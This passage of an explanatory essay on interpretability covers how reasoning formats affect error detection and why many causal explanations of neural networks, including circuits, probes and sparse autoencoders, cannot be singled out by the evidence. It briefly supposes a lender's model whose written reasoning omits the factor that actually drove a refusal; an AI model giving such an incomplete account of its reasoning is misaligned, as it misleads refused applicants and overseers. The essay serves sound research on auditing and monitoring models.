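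The most popular format, a plan followed by its execution, was one of the worst for finding errors. Plain step-by-step reasoning was the best, and people also rated it the easiest to understand and the one they would rely on most. The largest group said the series of smaller problems made errors easiest to locate, but that format produced the most false alarms. A company that chose its format by customer preference could therefore make mistakes harder to spot.

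These percentages come from few judgments. Each participant checked only one problem for errors, so each format received at most 50 judgments, split between correct and altered solutions. A false-alarm rate of 7.7 per cent could be 2 judgments out of 26, and 20.8 per cent could be 5 out of 24. The gap in finding errors between plain steps and the plan format is wider and less likely to be chance, but the formats also differed in length and wording, and all the text came from one model.

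Lim and colleagues did not test whether the reasoning was faithful, and their task doesn't require readers to know. Someone checking a sum can tell whether the steps are valid without knowing whether the model used them. A refused applicant also needs to know whether the stated reasons led to the refusal. Suppose the Finnish lender had used a language model whose written reasoning included income but left out mother tongue. Every step might have been true, and no format would have helped the applicant find the omission.

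## Whether the evidence can single out one causal explanation

If an auditor suspects that a lender's model used an applicant's mother tongue but left it out of the stated reasons for refusing a loan, she has to test the model itself. If two different explanations of the refusal fit every result she gets, she has no grounds for giving the applicant one instead of the other. An explanation is identifiable if the available evidence is enough to distinguish it from its rivals. Researchers who study the insides of networks usually write as if their explanations were identifiable, but several recent papers argue that many are not.

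### Two routes to one refusal

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues show how the problem arises in a network with only two inner units. The input *X* is 0 or 1. Units *A* and *B* each copy it, and the output *Y* is 1 if *A* or *B* is 1. For example, *X* = 1 could stand for a missed payment and *Y* = 1 for a refused loan.

| What the researcher does | *Y* when *X* = 0 | *Y* when *X* = 1 |
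|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Removes *A* (sets it to 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Removes *B* (sets it to 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Removes both | 0 | 0 |
| Sets *A* to 1 | 1 | 1 |

Removing either unit alone changes nothing, because the other still carries the information. Removing both makes the network approve everybody.

A circuit is a part of a network that is supposed to perform a task by itself. The usual test is to remove everything outside the circuit and check that the outputs stay the same. Here *A* and *B* each pass alone, and they also pass together. One researcher could report that *A* is the circuit for refusing loans and another that *B* is, and both circuits would have perfect scores.

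Choosing the simplest explanation rules out the pair but leaves *A* and *B* tied, and there is no principled way to break the tie because swapping them gives the same network. Another experiment can separate the three explanations. If the researcher sets *A* to 1 when *X* is 0, the network refuses the loan, but it would approve the loan if only *B* mattered. Setting *B* to 1 likewise refutes the explanation that only *A* matters. Only the circuit with both units fits these results, so a preference for simplicity would have excluded the correct explanation.

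Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that an effect has several causes, each enough to produce it. It also defeats the simplest counterfactual test, since the refusal would still have happened if either *A* or *B* alone had been absent. Large networks seem to have many such spare routes. When researchers removed components they knew to be important, they found that others compensated, which they named the hydra effect. The experiment that will separate the rival explanations is obvious in the example, but in a large network a spare route may operate only on certain inputs, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal it.

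### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

A method can also produce an explanation when there is nothing to explain. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If 1,000 places are tested and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, about 50 will pass by luck. The standard remedy is a correction for multiple comparisons. The simplest version divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.005 per cent for each of the 1,000 places.

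Méloux and colleagues did something similar with BERT, a language model from 2018, after giving it random weights. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and looked for patterns in its activations associated with positive or negative reviews. They deliberately made no correction, and some patterns passed the 5 per cent test. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from the activations, and it did better than guessing.

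A correction for multiple comparisons would remove the correlations, but it would not solve the problem with the probe. A random network passes on traces of the words it receives, and a word like "dreadful" helps predict the label. The probe's success can therefore be real even though the network has learned nothing about films.

The correction would not have helped with an older example either. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues studied saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a model's answer. Some maps still looked plausible after the researchers randomised the model's weights. People judged the maps by eye, so there were no statistical tests to correct.

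Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested sparse autoencoders, which are networks that researchers use to split another network's activations into features. They trained the autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of the same models. Another language model described each feature from examples, then used its description to judge which words in other passages activated the feature. In the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones.

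Those descriptions may still have been accurate. A random network responds to "Tuesday" in much the same way each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for the word. When Heap and colleagues replaced each word with fresh random numbers every time it occurred, the scores fell nearly to chance. One difference was that the trained networks' features responded to a wider range of words in the deeper layers, while the random networks' features stayed tied to one word or a few. A high score therefore shows that a description fits a feature, but not that the network learned the feature in training.

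Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoders instead of the network. They fixed part of each autoencoder at random values, or kept it close to them, and trained the rest on an ordinary trained model. These restricted autoencoders came close to normal ones on standard tests, scoring 0.87 compared with 0.90 for how well descriptions fitted the features, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 for editing facts in the model. The version kept close to random values could still learn a good deal, because a feature's direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point, and such a direction can also have a similarity of 0.6 with something the autoencoder has learned.

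Their other experiment is harder to dismiss because they knew which features the autoencoders should find. They made artificial activations from 3,200 features, some common and some rare. Three of the four kinds of autoencoder they tried found only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, mostly the most common ones, and the best kind found 43 per cent. Yet all four explained about 71 per cent of the variance. A good score on this measure, which Anthropic also used to judge its translations of activations into English, evidently does not guarantee that the features found are the right ones.

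### Four kinds of failure

Méloux and colleagues sort these problems into four kinds. Estimation error includes the salmon's problem and results that change with the random seed or the choice of data. Misspecification means even the best explanation of the permitted form fits badly, as would happen if a straight line were fitted to the pneumonia model's curve for age. Non-identifiability means several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The last kind is a mismatch between measurement and claim, as when a researcher reads sentiment from a network's activations and reports that the network computes sentiment.

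The random BERT example combines estimation error with a mismatch. Ordinary statistics can handle estimation error, and comparison with random networks exposes many mismatches. Neither would help with the two-unit network, where the data are perfect and *A* does affect the output. Méloux and colleagues therefore regard non-identifiability as the deepest of the four problems.

Evidence can fail to single out one causal explanation for two reasons, which need different remedies. When methods only observe a network, as probes do, many patterns predict the same thing, so researchers should restrict the explanations they allow. When methods intervene on the network, the problem is overdetermination, so researchers should try more varied interventions.

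### Counting every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied how common rival explanations are by training networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example had two inner layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They assumed that each inner neuron, or group of neurons, represents a simple logical step such as "both inputs are 1", and then searched in two ways.

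Researchers ran two searches for explanations of how a neural network computed XOR. In the first, they listed every circuit in the network and kept the 85 that still computed XOR with the rest of the network removed. For each of these, they listed every consistent way to read its neurons as logical steps, and found about 536 on average, or more than 45,000 in all. In the second, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could hold their intermediate steps. They tested each assignment of steps to neurons with the swaps used in causal abstraction, and 159 assignments, including some for each algorithm, got a perfect score.

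Widening the inner layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment. But networks trained to do several tasks at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four tasks.

Some of these rival explanations differ in little more than wording. For one network, the paper lists every assignment that worked. Two of the formulas, "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)", use the same two neurons. A neuron that separates "at least one" from "neither" can carry either label, so the two formulas describe one mechanism. But either of two neurons can fill that role, and explanations that choose different neurons really disagree, as *A* and *B* do.

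It is uncertain how far these results apply to language models. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. In the small networks, the number of explanations rose with size but fell when the network performed more tasks, and language models are both much larger and perform many more tasks. The researchers accept that the problem may disappear in large models, but say that anyone who believes this has to show why.

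### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Causal abstraction depends on a mapping between a network's activations and the variables of a small causal model. Researchers usually allow only linear mappings, in which a variable corresponds to weighted combinations of neurons, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any reversible mapping is allowed, one can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs the task.

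The proof makes five assumptions:

- One could list the possible inputs, as one can with texts.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues think these are reasonable in practice, though they note that some networks break the second or the third.

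The reason is that the mapping can act as a lookup table. If every input produces a distinct pattern of activations, a complicated enough mapping can identify the input from the pattern and return the value the algorithm requires. After a swap, it can select a pattern that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. The mapping then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

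The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. In one task, a model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to name the recipient, Juana. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order of the names. With flexible mappings, Sutter and colleagues got perfect scores on untrained Pythia models of every size they tried. With linear mappings, the score on their largest model rose roughly in step with the model's ability and came close to perfect only after full training.

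The flexible mappings failed when the test used names that had not appeared in their training, evidently because they had memorised facts about particular names. Testing a mapping on new material is therefore useful, and the swaps between months and sums in Llama are better evidence than a perfect score on one kind of question would be.

### What evidence about refusals supports

Joshi and colleagues do not conclude that researchers should give up on causal explanations. They want each claim to match its evidence, and they use the rungs of Pearl's ladder to sort out which claims are justified. Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests:

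| What the researcher finds | What she can conclude | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Activations in one layer predict whether the model refuses | One can decode refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here changes refusals under the tested conditions | This is *the* mechanism, or it will also work against new tricks |
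| For one harmful request that the model obeyed, a certain change would have made it refuse | The change would have caused a refusal in this run | The same change would work for other requests |

The proposed remedy is identifiability, under which a researcher should state exactly what quantity she wants to know, which interventions would reveal it, and which explanations her evidence cannot tell apart. For the two-unit network, she should report all three circuits that the removal tests did not rule out.

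Joshi and colleagues describe claims about single cases as largely unverifiable, even though anyone with the network can rerun the same request. Part of the difficulty is deciding what to hold fixed. In the two-unit network, *A* was not necessary for the refusal if *B* is left to run as usual, but it was necessary if *B* is held at 0. Once the researcher states which condition she means, one run shows whether *A* was necessary. A refused applicant is also asking about a single case, so it matters less to her that the answer may not extend to other people.

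Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. A typical paper intervened on some components, then wrote that those components "encode" a concept or are "the circuit" for a behaviour. This was a pilot study, and it depended on a judgment about what such wording means, since some authors may use "encodes" as shorthand for a weaker claim.

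Lin and Liu (2026) propose in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that researchers state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and how they identify the cause. Researchers should also number their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how their conclusions would change if an assumption failed. Lin and Liu summarize their argument as "Validation is not identification." For example, someone who patches activations assumes that the patch does not activate a pathway the network does not normally use. A large effect on the output does not test this assumption, since the effect could travel through that pathway.

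Economists already follow a similar custom, which has clarified what their disputes are about without ending them. Lin and Liu's evidence that the field needs it is weaker than their main figure suggests. They report that none of 30 papers had a section on identification assumptions, but the people who coded those papers read only abstracts and basic details, where such a section would not appear. A closer look at ten papers also found no such section, though six discussed some assumptions. The argument does not depend on these counts, because a reader cannot judge a causal claim without knowing its assumptions.

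### Ways to narrow the choice

One reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only linear mappings. This rules out the codebook, and the linear scores followed what the model had learned. But a researcher needs a reason to think the network stores the information linearly, and there is evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear view in their own example but admit that they cannot justify it formally. Their linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model, so even the linear mappings may have learned part of the task.

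Another reply is to describe the network more coarsely. If one treats *A* and *B* as a single variable, "the network's record of the missed payment", they no longer compete as explanations, because the missed payment sets the record and the record causes the refusal. This is enough for an applicant, who has no interest in which unit held the record, but an engineer who wants to stop the model from using missed payments has to know that there are two units to remove. Méloux and colleagues consider this approach promising, but the assignments their earlier work found in the XOR networks show that current tests do not single out one coarse description.

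Comparison with random networks gives a cheap way to exclude some false discoveries. A researcher runs the same analysis on the trained network and on *N* copies with random weights, then calculates

*p* = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (*N* + 1)

If none of 20 random copies does as well as the trained network, *p* is 1/21, or just under 5 per cent. Méloux and colleagues applied this test to the ordinary trained BERT, using 1,000 film-review sentences and 100 random copies. Probes for sentiment beat guessing by a wide margin in every layer, but they did not do significantly better than probes on the random copies in any layer. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than those on the random copies only in the middle layers.

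This experiment cannot show that training gave BERT information about sentiment, though BERT may still have that information. Comparing a trained network with random copies also cannot decide between two explanations of the trained network. If *A* alone and *B* alone both score perfectly, both will beat the random copies.

### Accepting any explanation that works

Pragmatists reply that nobody needs a unique explanation. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics start from different basic quantities but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is convenient. Likewise, pragmatists consider an explanation of a network good enough if it helps people predict and control its behavior. Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind want researchers to judge their methods by success on well-chosen practical tasks. Ideas from AlphaZero helped grandmasters even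 though nobody had proved that those ideas alone explained the program's moves.

Joshi and colleagues answer that success on one task is useful only if it carries over to others. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stopped working when someone rephrased the question, and probes that failed on new kinds of data. If two explanations fit the test equally well but differ elsewhere, the test cannot show which will fail. The pragmatists also want methods that work on new cases, so this does not refute them, but it does mean they cannot ignore rival explanations.

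How much uniqueness matters also depends on who is using the explanation. Suppose that one explanation of a credit model names the applicant's address and another names his mother tongue, and that the two facts usually go together. A manager who wants to forecast next month's refusals could use either explanation. The applicant and the tribunal could not, because the law treats the two facts differently. The lender can settle this dispute by changing each input separately and rerunning the model. The effect of a precisely stated intervention on a network is always identifiable, because someone can carry it out. The evidence often does not settle the further claim that a particular component is where the decision happens.

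### What would settle the dispute

Researchers who hope to find the one algorithm a network runs could test their methods blind on a mix of random networks and networks built to run a known algorithm. They would have a strong case if a method consistently found the right algorithm, rejected its rivals and found nothing in the random networks. They would also need to show that, in models of realistic size, further interventions leave only one explanation, apart from differences of wording. Korznikov and colleagues ran a small test of this kind using artificial activations, and most of the autoencoders failed it.

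Two incompatible explanations of the same behaviour in a large language model would settle the question in the sceptics' favour if both used linear mappings and both kept succeeding on new inputs as researchers added interventions designed to separate them. Many rival explanations fit the XOR networks, but those networks have only a handful of neurons.

The pragmatists' view is the easiest to test. Researchers could take several explanations that predict a model's behaviour equally well, choose among them at random, and use them to monitor or correct the model on new kinds of input. If the choice made no difference, uniqueness would not matter for that purpose. But if some explanations failed, and the earlier evidence had not shown which ones would, engineers would need identifiable explanations as much as refused applicants do.
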